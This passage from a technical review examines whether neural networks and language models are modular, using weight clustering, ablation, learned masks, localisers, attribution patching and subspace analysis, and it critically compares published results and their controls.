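| Training | n-cut | n-cut, shuffled | Crossing share | Crossing share, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% |
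| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% | 86% |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |

Every network in the table was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. But most of the weight still crosses between groups, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Pruning lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies almost as much as that of the originals, so most of its effect comes from having fewer weights. Dropout made a larger difference relative to the shuffled copies, especially when combined with pruning. This may be because dropout creates near-copies of units, as it did in *Clustering units in neural networks*, and units with the same strong links tend to end up in the same cluster.

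Other networks gave mixed results. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across a whole image, were less clusterable than their shuffled copies after pruning. Larger ones trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were clearly more clusterable than their copies only with both pruning and dropout. Six well-known networks trained by other researchers on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but sometimes by a tiny margin. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.13, against 4.19 for its copies, and the difference was significant only because the copies hardly varied.

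When Filan and colleagues divided the networks into two groups instead of twelve, none of the pruned digit networks divided more cleanly than its shuffled copies. The two groups were probably the front and back halves of the network. If a network has five equally strong sets of weights, cutting through the middle set gives an n-cut of 0.4, close to the 0.33 they measured, and shuffling weights within layers wouldn't change this value.

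They also varied the task to find out what makes networks clusterable. In one version, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name them, the gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04. This fits the idea that independent sub-tasks produce separate groups.

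Two other experiments fit less well with the idea that clusters handle separate sub-tasks. In one, networks learned two unrelated kinds of image, handwritten digits and sets of vertical lines to count. If different regions specialised in different kinds of input, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either kind alone. Instead, their n-cut of 7.96 fell between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Filan and colleagues warn against generalising from such an artificial dataset, but it is their closest test of whether separate subjects get separate sub-networks. In the other experiment, networks that memorised 3,000 images of random noise with random labels were also more clusterable than their shuffled copies, although random labels contain no sub-tasks to separate.

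### Lesioning the clusters

A cluster found in the weights may have no distinct function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for one in image classifiers. They split each cluster by layer, disabled one layer's part at a time, and compared the damage with that caused by disabling each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

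More clusters than expected by chance were unusually important for accuracy, but the typical cluster often was not. Hod and colleagues scored the average damage to accuracy on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the same damage as random groups. For clusters found in the weights of the whole network, the score was 1.21 in the ImageNet network VGG-16, 0.93 in ResNet-18 and 0.68 in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The method can therefore help find some important groups, but it doesn't divide a whole network into them.

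If a cluster served particular classes, such as trucks, disabling it should hurt those classes much more than others. Hod and colleagues measured the difference between the worst-hit and least-hit class. The average difference was smaller for clusters than for random groups in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, even in VGG-16, where disabling clusters did more damage overall. This result counts against specialisation by class, but a cluster could still perform a function that many classes depend on, such as detecting a texture.

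Another test gives some support for that possibility. Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite each cluster as strongly as possible. In most networks, a single image could excite a cluster more strongly than one could excite a random group of units, so the cluster's members probably respond to related visual features. This is partly expected, because units in a cluster are often strongly linked to the same earlier units.

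They repeated everything with clusters based on correlations between the units' activations, and these did about as well as clusters based on weights. The two methods may have found different clusters.

### Units that belong to two groups

All of these studies partition the units into groups, with each unit in exactly one group, so they cannot represent the shared members that the organisation claim requires. Suppose two groups each have internal links with a total strength of 10 and no links to each other, while another unit, h, has links of strength 5 to each group. Putting h in either group gives an n-cut of 5/35 + 5/25, or about 0.34, more than three times the score of the good division above. Making h a third group gives 1.4, since all of its links then cross a boundary. A high n-cut can therefore occur when a network has many shared units or when it has no groups. The crossing shares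 of 70 to 84 per cent in the digit networks are compatible with both.

Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their clustering can force a shared neuron into only one of the groups that use it. They reached a success rate of 10.3 per cent in causal tests by pooling the groups found at six levels of detail; the best single level reached only 5.7 per cent. The pooled groups can overlap, but a small group nested inside a larger version of itself also counts as overlap.

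Network scientists have two main ways to represent shared members directly. The first gives each node a membership strength for every group, as *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes, so unit h would belong half to one group and half to the other. *Line Graphs, Link Partitions and Overlapping Communities* (2009) proposes the second, which groups the links instead of the nodes. A node then belongs to every group that contains one of its links, so h is a full member of both.

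Sorting links into groups suits neural networks in one respect, because their links are the weights that training adjusts. But *Link communities reveal multiscale complexity in networks* (2009) assigns each link to only one group, while one weight may contribute to several functions. Methods that split each weight into a sum of components avoid this restriction.

Weak links also cause difficulty, because a link between two groups has to go into one of them or into a group of its own (*Community detection in networks*, 2016). If the weak r–q link in the earlier example goes with p–q, r joins both groups because of a single weak connection. In a layer where every unit links to every unit in the next, this could make nearly every unit shared.

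*Overlapping community detection in networks based on link partitioning* (2019) notes that there is no widely accepted measure of quality for overlapping groups. Existing methods also give little guidance on telling real shared nodes from noise, according to *Shared Nodes of Overlapping Communities in Complex Networks* (2025). Any overlap these methods find in a network's weights would therefore need at least a comparison with the overlap they find in shuffled weights.

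### Sub-functions that share inputs

Researchers can check the groups they find against the right answer if they design the task themselves. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (*Neural Sculpting*, 2023) trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn one row of 0s and 1s into another. In the simplest case, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and two others only on the last two inputs.

Patil and colleagues measured how strongly each input was linked to each output by multiplying the absolute weights along every path between them and adding up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than those between related ones. With two or three hidden layers, the difference was not significant at any width they tried, although the networks answered every case correctly. Absolute weights don't show that positive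 and negative paths can cancel, or that an inactive unit blocks every path through it. The graphs that Filan and colleagues used also rely on absolute weights, so they miss both effects too.

To reveal the structure, Patil and colleagues pruned whole units and then individual connections, retraining after each step, until the network could no longer keep its accuracy. They grouped the units in each layer that led to the same later units, then joined groups in neighbouring layers that connected mostly to each other. Unlike a learned weight mask, this procedure does not need a list of functions to look for. In networks trained to classify two images of digits separately, it found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 cases.

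In the harder cases, two sub-functions took four inputs each and shared anywhere from none to all of them. With three shared inputs, the method usually still sorted the inputs correctly and, in deeper networks, separated the units near the outputs, but the early hidden units often formed a single module. With all four inputs shared, the structure varied between networks. Some had one module throughout, while others had a common early module that divided in two later. In others, some early units served one output module and the rest served both. Patil and colleagues could not match some of these structures to any valid way of breaking down the function.

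A single early module is not necessarily a mistake, since the network may have learned intermediate results that both sub-functions need. Pruning units encourages this because one shared set is smaller than two separate ones. Such sharing is reuse, like that of unit A in the four-unit network, and not evidence of extra capacity, but Nencka and colleagues' method would count it as overlap.

Network depth also affected the result. In another task, networks with too few layers for all the levels of the function merged the intermediate and final sub-functions into one module. Networks trained on the same function can therefore develop different structures.

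### Training networks to be clusterable

Another approach is to change the network before training. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags and weakened the initial weights between units with different tags. After training and pruning, digit-recognition networks had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, while accuracy on new images was almost the same, at 98.3 against 98.4 per cent. The task evidently constrained the structure little, since random tags could change it this much.

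Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, went further and rewarded clusterability throughout training. They measured it in each layer as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

which is about 1/k by chance for k equal clusters. They first applied spectral clustering to ordinary networks. A network trained on CIFAR-10 reached only about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5, and Golechha and colleagues judged such clusters too entangled to help with interpretation. The small language model Pythia-70m did no better, and with more clusters it was at or near chance:

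| Clusters | Chance | Pythia-70m | After training for clusterability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last column shows the result of adding C to the training objective for two passes through the data. Golechha and colleagues chose arbitrary blocks of units as the clusters in advance, so this training creates modules rather than revealing existing ones.

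They then compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without this objective. For each class, they removed the connections that didn't contribute to recognising it and counted the parameters in the remaining circuit. These circuits had on average 61.25 per cent more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Part of this difference may be due to sparsity, because a layer with four nearly separate clusters has only about a quarter of its possible connections even before any are removed. A network with equally few connections in random places would be a useful control.

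The clustered network recognised each class with more than 95 per cent accuracy. That figure is probably for training images, since the network had only one convolutional layer and the much deeper networks of Filan and colleagues reached 86 to 91 per cent on new images.

Some of the four clusters specialised by class. Switching off one cluster badly reduced accuracy on trucks, and switching off another did the same for deer. Each of these two clusters could also recognise its class with the other three switched off. This second test is weaker than it sounds, because a network that labelled every image "deer" would also get every deer right. Still, the two results together come closer to a double dissociation than anything Hod and colleagues found in ordinary networks.

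The evidence for specialisation in language models is weaker. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with a clusterability objective and four clusters, then tested each cluster alone on examples that the intact model got right. In about 1 per cent of cases no single cluster was enough, compared with about 30 per cent in a model fine-tuned without the objective. But in many cases any one of three clusters was enough, which suggests that the clusters were largely interchangeable rather than specialised.

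Separating a layer into clusters may also reduce the number of features it can represent. Golechha and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its size. If each feature must stay within one cluster, several small clusters can hold far fewer features than one large layer. They present this as an advantage because it leaves fewer features to search through, but it also means that sharing units across the layer can let the layer represent more.

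Connection structure predicts function reliably only when groups of units are almost completely separated. Two groups with no path between them cannot influence each other, but even a few connections can carry the information that matters. In Béna and Goodman's toy networks, for example, the threshold of Q = 0.49 corresponds to only about 1 per cent of the possible cross-connections. Ordinary trained networks are much less separated than that. A cluster of strong weights in one of them is a reasonable candidate for an ablation test, but its boundaries are weak evidence of what it does or which of its units also work for other groups.

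## Sub-networks found by switching parts off

With the methods in the last two sections, researchers first look for groups and then investigate their functions. They can also start from a function and search for the parts that a network needs to perform it. A sub-network found this way has at least one known function, but other functions may also depend on some or all of its parts.

### Double dissociation

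Suppose switching off group A lowers a model's arithmetic score from 90 to 50 per cent and its grammar score from 90 to 88. A looks like an arithmetic module, but arithmetic may just be more fragile than grammar, so that this much damage anywhere would hurt it more. A double dissociation therefore also requires the opposite result, in which switching off another group, B, lowers grammar to 50 per cent and arithmetic only to 88. Fragility can't explain both results, because arithmetic would have to be both more and less fragile than grammar.

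Comparing a group with random groups, as Hod and colleagues did, is a weaker test. It shows that the group matters more than an average one, but not that it matters for one thing in particular.

The logic of switching parts off comes from the study of brain damage. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) point out in *The LLM Language Network* that people with damage limited to the brain's language areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic or reason about what others believe.

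A double dissociation can occur even when A and B share members, since the shared members may contribute little to either task. Both tasks may also depend on parts in neither group, which a double dissociation does not test.

### Learning which weights a function needs

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* looks for modules among weights instead of units. Two functions can pass signals through the same unit by way of different weights, in which case the unit is little more than a shared wire. The method learns a mask, a list of which weights to keep:

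1. Train the network in the normal way, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number lᵢ, and keep the weight with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)). This probability starts at 0.9.
3. Run the network on examples of one function only, such as addition, with a random sample of weights switched off according to these probabilities.
4. Adjust the numbers lᵢ to reduce the error plus a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which pushes out weights that the function does not need.
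5. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above one half.

The mask can only keep or remove each weight. If it could also rescale weights, it could add a new function to the network instead of isolating an existing one. Even so, choosing among so many subsets is a kind of training, and a mask might select a sub-network that the intact network never uses in that way. A useful check is to invert the mask, so that it removes exactly the weights it had kept. If the function then fails, the intact network did depend on those weights.

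To see whether different functions use different weights, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers (keeping the last two digits of the result), with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, so the networks specialised to some extent. The overlap was low partly because multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every weight that addition used, the Jaccard index could not exceed 1/3.8, or about 0.26.

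To test for reuse, they trained other networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. One adder could serve both. The table gives accuracy after removing the weights that each sum needed, for a simple feedforward network and for an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several time steps:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
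|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | none | 100% | 100% |
| Feedforward | those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This very clean double dissociation means that the networks failed the test of reuse, because they had learned addition twice, in separate places. A double dissociation therefore shows that two parts are separable, but not that they do different things. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

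In another experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. It shared few weights between tasks until a layer ran out of free ones.

In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers found weights used for only one class by comparing a mask trained on all ten classes with masks trained on nine. Without the weights used only for airplanes, the network did much worse on airplanes and only slightly worse on everything else. It mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found no such specialisation in their clusters, but a mask can select weights from anywhere in the network, so class-specific weights need not form a cluster.

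### Borrowing a test from brain imaging

Training a mask for every function is slow in a large model. AlKhamissi and colleagues instead used a localiser, a procedure neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and recorded the outputs of every transformer block (an attention layer together with its MLP). They then ranked the outputs by how much more strongly each responded to sentences than to invented words, and set the top 1 per cent to zero. This was about 1,300 of the 131,072 outputs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

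Zeroing the language units badly damaged performance on language tests in all ten models tested, while zeroing the same number of random units had little effect. With its language units zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". Performance dropped clearly even when only 0.125 per cent of the units were zeroed.

This is only half of a double dissociation. As AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units fails at every task put to it in words because it can't understand them. They also used localisers to find units for demanding reasoning, by comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and for social reasoning, by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing these units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social tasks.

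The language units may simply be coordinates with extreme values, rather than units specific to language. This could also explain the masking results of Liu and colleagues. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) raises this objection and adds that rounding such values is enough to make a model work badly. As in the Galactica experiment, which units belong to the group also depends on the choice of axes.

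In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that switching off very few neurons can disable a whole model. They looked for neurons that were among the most active on all of four very different prompts, counting the channels of attention layers as neurons too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90, or 0.0072 per cent of the total. Zeroing these reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual mathematics and programming to exactly zero, while zeroing 90 random neurons changed the scores very little. An experimenter who tested only mathematics might have wrongly concluded that the 90 neurons were specific to mathematics.

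A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested localisers for mathematical and social reasoning on eleven language models and five models that also process images. Removing the selected units did not harm performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On all three tests of social reasoning, removing the mathematics units did more damage than removing the social units, the opposite of what separate modules would produce. The social localiser used only 20 stories, so it may have been too noisy to find the right units. Even so, the results show that a difference in activity is a poor guide to which units a task depends on.

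### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

A fairer intervention gives a neuron a value that it could normally have. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a minimal pair, which is two versions of a problem with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". They then run the first version again, but replace one neuron's activation with its value from the second. If this makes the model more likely to choose "is", the neuron helped it to choose "are".

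A large model has millions of neurons, and patching them individually would take a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, from one run on each version and one calculation of gradients:

scoreᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation, and L is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. The derivative has the same role as in the score that Shilov and colleagues used. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its derivative is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A second neuron whose activation goes from 6 to 1 scores zero if its derivative is zero, because the difference doesn't affect the model's choice of verb.

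The formula assumes that the effect grows linearly from the small change to the full replacement, which is often inaccurate. According to Hanna and colleagues, such estimates rank parts better than they measure the size of each effect. They are therefore suitable for choosing which neurons to test but can't replace the test.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

The largest experiment of this kind is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, and 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks:

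- The eight language tasks cover grammar, word forms and word categories.
- The 20 formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code, such as "86 + 15 =" against "86 + 16 =".
- The nine physical tasks concern everyday objects, such as whether charcoal or a steel blade reflects the light of a torch.
- The nine social tasks concern feelings, beliefs, relationships and norms, such as how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition.

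Han and colleagues included a task for a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They scored the hidden neurons of the MLP layers, where the choice of axes is not arbitrary. For each task they kept the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1 per cent of the model's MLP neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons.

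Overlap between tasks, measured with the Jaccard index, averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. The difference appeared in each of the six models, and the models largely agreed on which tasks overlapped most.

To test whether the neurons mattered, they took the top neurons of one task and patched them while the model worked on a different task, using values from the alternative version of that second task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. By domain, the results were:

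| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning weighs heavily in the averages because it has the most tasks, supplying 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs in the patching experiment. If all four domains count equally, the average loss within a domain is 19.1 points instead of 25.9, and the average overlap is about 11 per cent instead of 12.9.

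Language is the clearest case. Patching language neurons hardly affected the other domains, and patching the other domains' neurons lowered performance on language tasks by only 0.4 points. These results form a double dissociation between language and the other domains. Neither the activity-based groups nor the clusters of weights showed this in ordinary networks. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Patching neurons from other domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, about half as much as patching social neurons did, and neither comparison for this domain was statistically significant.

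Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by the overlap between their sub-networks, without giving it the domains. The groups matched the domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. This does not show that the tasks naturally form four groups, because the algorithm had to produce four. The link with the brain is also partly an assumption, because many of these tasks have not yet been tested in a brain scanner.

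### How much overlap would chance produce?

Whether 3.0 per cent is a small overlap depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model has two million neurons, and each of two tasks has a set of 2,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent. If the sets were random, each neuron in the first would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the second, so they would share about two neurons. Together the sets would contain about 3,998 different neurons, and the Jaccard index would be 2/3,998, or about 0.05 per cent.

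Two sets of this size with an index of 3.0 per cent share about 117 neurons, nearly 60 times as many as chance would produce. That is still less than 6 per cent of either set, so Han and colleagues' description, "largely distinct", is fair. Two sets with an index of 12.9 per cent share about 457 neurons, or 23 per cent of each. Most of the top neurons for one task are therefore not top neurons for another, even in the same domain.

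Hanna and colleagues give the exact probability that two random sets share k members. For two sets of n from a total of N, it is

P(k) = C(n, k) × C(N − n, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two shared neurons expected, the probability of 117 or more is practically zero. The significance test that Han and colleagues report doesn't address this point. It shuffles the domain labels among the tasks, which tests whether overlap is greater within domains than between them, and not whether the overlap between domains exceeds chance.

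Random sets understate the overlap expected by chance, because the neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. If each set came from the same quarter of the model, chance would produce eight shared neurons instead of two, and an index of 0.2 per cent. Chance would produce the observed 117 only if the sets came from a pool of about 34,000 neurons, little more than a single layer in these models, so the layers can't explain most of the overlap. Some neurons may still score highly on almost any task because they have large activations or strong links to the output. Correcting for each neuron's general tendency to score highly would show how much of the 3.0 per cent remains.

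The cut-off of 0.1 per cent is also a choice. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with other cut-offs in all six models, and the patching in Qwen2.5-32B. The chance column gives the index for random sets of the same size:

| Share of neurons per task | Overlap within | Overlap across | Chance | Loss within | Loss across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
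| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The domains become much less distinct as the sets grow. With 5 per cent of the neurons, overlap within a domain is 1.4 times the overlap across domains, and patching one domain's neurons lowers scores on the other domains' tasks by more than 16 points. Larger sets always overlap more by chance, but that doesn't explain the additional losses. The highest-scoring neurons do separate by domain, but the separation fades gradually down the ranking, with no sign of a boundary where one module ends.

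### Is it only vocabulary?

Like the subjects in the Galactica experiment, these domains differ in vocabulary: physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Minimal pairs reduce this problem because the words both versions share usually make less difference to the activations than the words that change. Han and colleagues also ran two kinds of control that Nencka and colleagues did not.

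For the first, Han and colleagues applied the same procedure to GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do the language tasks but not the others. Overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. GPT-2 represents social and physical words, so vocabulary alone evidently does not guarantee the full pattern. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a problem, which left little behaviour for attribution patching to trace. Its results therefore give only limited information about what a successful model would look like if it relied on vocabulary.

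The second control measured prompt similarity in four ways and sorted the tasks by each measure instead of by shared neurons. The match with the four domains was well below the 0.78 for shared neurons in every case. It was 0.12 for word counts, 0.36 for standard word vectors, 0.39 for a model that compares sentence meanings, and 0.04 for Qwen's own input vectors. In a regression, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after allowing for each kind of similarity. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three simpler measures, but only 0.14 with the sentence model. Shared meaning therefore accounts for more of the pattern than the simpler measures suggest, and a better measure of meaning might reduce the coefficient further.

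The tasks' shared format is another possible explanation. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. The template is identical in both versions of a pair, but the model may still use the same neurons to copy the right label from the examples, regardless of the physics. However, the model used the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in symbols and in words, which look very different, and this is evidence against the format explanation. Testing both physical and social tasks in several formats would separate the two explanations.

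### What minimal pairs leave out

Attribution patching gives a neuron a score of zero if its activation is the same in both versions of a problem, even if the model needs that neuron. To solve "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", a model must recognise digits, detect the plus sign and prepare to output a number. A neuron that does any of this identically for both problems scores zero. The method finds neurons that carry the difference between two answers, so it may miss the neurons that domains share.

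Han and colleagues may well have missed the neurons that Ji and colleagues found. These neurons are essential to every task, but their average activations are high and vary little from one prompt or token to another, so the activations may differ little between two similar prompts. Nobody seems to have checked how many of these neurons are in the sets that Han and colleagues selected, but the low overlap between domains is compatible with the domains sharing many neurons.

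Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. This misses any neuron that contributes only while the model processes earlier words, and so probably leaves out much of the language processing that reasoning tasks need.

The patching experiment has the same limitation. Replacing a neuron's activation with an identical value changes nothing, so a neuron that does the same work in both versions would appear unnecessary. Where the values differ, the replacement gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, whereas a brain lesion removes something without adding false information.

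Setting the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero, or to their average value, resembles a lesion more closely than patching does. These interventions lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by only 1.5 to 8.5 points, compared with 5.6 to 32.9 points for patching. Accuracy in other domains fell by less than one point, so the effects were still selective. But the model could do most of each task without these neurons. Either other neurons carry the same information, or the selected ones are a small part of a much larger mechanism.

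In a single example, a larger lesion produced more recognisable symptoms. Han and colleagues set 5 per cent of the same model's neurons to zero and asked it how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. Without its language neurons, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. This is the pattern a double dissociation requires, though one hand-picked example can only illustrate it.

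### Circuits that can do the task alone

The top 0.1 per cent of neurons matter for a task, but they need not be enough to perform it. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that are enough. They treated each attention head and each whole MLP layer as a node, with an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another, and ranked the edges with a refined version of attribution patching. They then kept adding edges until the circuit was good enough, with every edge outside it carrying values from the alternative input. The measure was

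F = (m(circuit) − m(alternative)) / (m(model) − m(alternative))

where m is the score on the task. F is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model fed only the alternative input, and 1 if it does as well as the intact model. Every circuit had to reach at least 0.85.

They did this for five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five "formal" tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Five others were "functional", such as keeping track of which box contains an apple or naming a country's capital. The average circuit contained 0.7 to 3 per cent of the model's edges, depending on the task.

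The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. If language had its own sub-network, formal tasks should overlap much more with each other than with functional tasks. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance. By chance, two circuits that each contain 2 per cent of the edges would have an index of about 0.01. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country of a given capital overlapped most, at 0.43.

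Every circuit included every MLP layer, and most of the edges common to all circuits ran from one MLP to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone. Removing it from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10, so different pairs of tasks also share different parts outside the backbone.

Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated F again. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the two kinds. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks in one group. Circuits of the same kind can therefore perform one another's tasks slightly better than circuits of different kinds can, even when they share few edges. However, a typical formal circuit recovers only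 about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

These results look much less modular than those of Han and colleagues, partly because the parts are coarser. If two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP layers, the edges between those layers count as shared. The stricter requirement probably matters too, because a circuit that can do the task alone must include the less specialised parts that a top-0.1-per-cent list leaves out. When Han and colleagues included 5 per cent of neurons, their overlaps of 14.1 and 10.2 per cent came close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for edges. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one study counts neurons and the other edges, but both suggest that mechanisms look less separate when a method includes more of each one.

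Neither study shows whether the shared neurons do the same job for both tasks, like unit A in the four-unit network, or carry unrelated signals, like unit B. Switching off whole neurons can't separate such signals, although ablating subspaces might.

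## Shared neurons, separate directions

Two functions can use all the same neurons and still be separable, if each depends on a different pattern of activity across them. Suppose function A adds an amount a to each of two neurons, while function B adds b to the first and subtracts b from the second:

n₁ = a + b

n₂ = a − b

Suppose sub-networks A and B store the values a and b in the same two neurons. A uses the direction (1, 1) and B uses (1, −1), so the neurons' activations are a + b and a − b. A later layer can recover a as half the sum of the activations and b as half their difference. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Half their sum is 3, and half their difference is 1.

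Switching off the first neuron leaves activations of 0 and 2. The later layer then computes 1 for a and −1 for b, so both functions fail. Switching off the second neuron leaves 4 and 0, and the layer computes 2 for both, which is also wrong. An experimenter who ablated only neurons would conclude that A and B were inseparable.

Removing the direction (1, 1) means subtracting the average of the two neurons, 3, from each, which leaves 1 and −1. Half the sum is now 0, but half the difference is still 1, so this removes A and leaves B intact. Removing (1, −1) instead sets both neurons to their average, which removes B and leaves A intact. This is a double dissociation, since each function can be removed without affecting the other, even though both use exactly the same neurons.

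### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three levels of modularity, which differ in how freely an experimenter may choose the axes. They take the activation vector h of a layer with D units, multiply it by a D × D matrix Q, and divide the resulting D numbers into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

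The first block should contain what function A needs and the second what function B needs. The residual block, z_res, holds everything else. To ablate A, they set z_A to zero and convert back to ordinary activations with the inverse of Q. The levels are:

- Unit-level modularity, where Q may only reorder the units, so each function needs its own neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity, where Q may also rotate the axes, which preserves all lengths and angles. The two-neuron example passes at this level, because turning the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with (1, 1) and (1, −1).
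- Linear modularity, where Q may also stretch and skew the axes, as long as the operation is reversible.

Some functions can be separated linearly, but only along skewed axes, because no pair of perpendicular axes separates them completely. If function A used the direction (1, 1) with strength a, and function B used (1, 0) with strength b, the two neurons' activations would be a + b and a. A later layer could read a from the second neuron and get b by subtracting the second activation from the first.

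The levels are nested because the linear level allows every rotation and the orthogonal level allows every reordering. The strictest level at which two functions separate therefore describes how the network arranges them.

Any linear map is allowed because the next layer starts by multiplying the activations by its weights, so it can read any coordinate that such a map produces. But this also makes the linear level lenient, since two directions can be almost parallel and still be separated if Q magnifies the tiny difference between them. Saha and colleagues therefore limit the condition number of Q, which is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest, and equals 1 for a rotation.

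### Networks that learn many tasks

The clearest tests use recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another at every time step. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained such networks on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks whose activation functions had no upper limit and never gave negative values, units usually formed clusters that were active in related tasks, and switching off a cluster mainly harmed performance on those tasks. Networks that used tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, mostly lacked such clusters.

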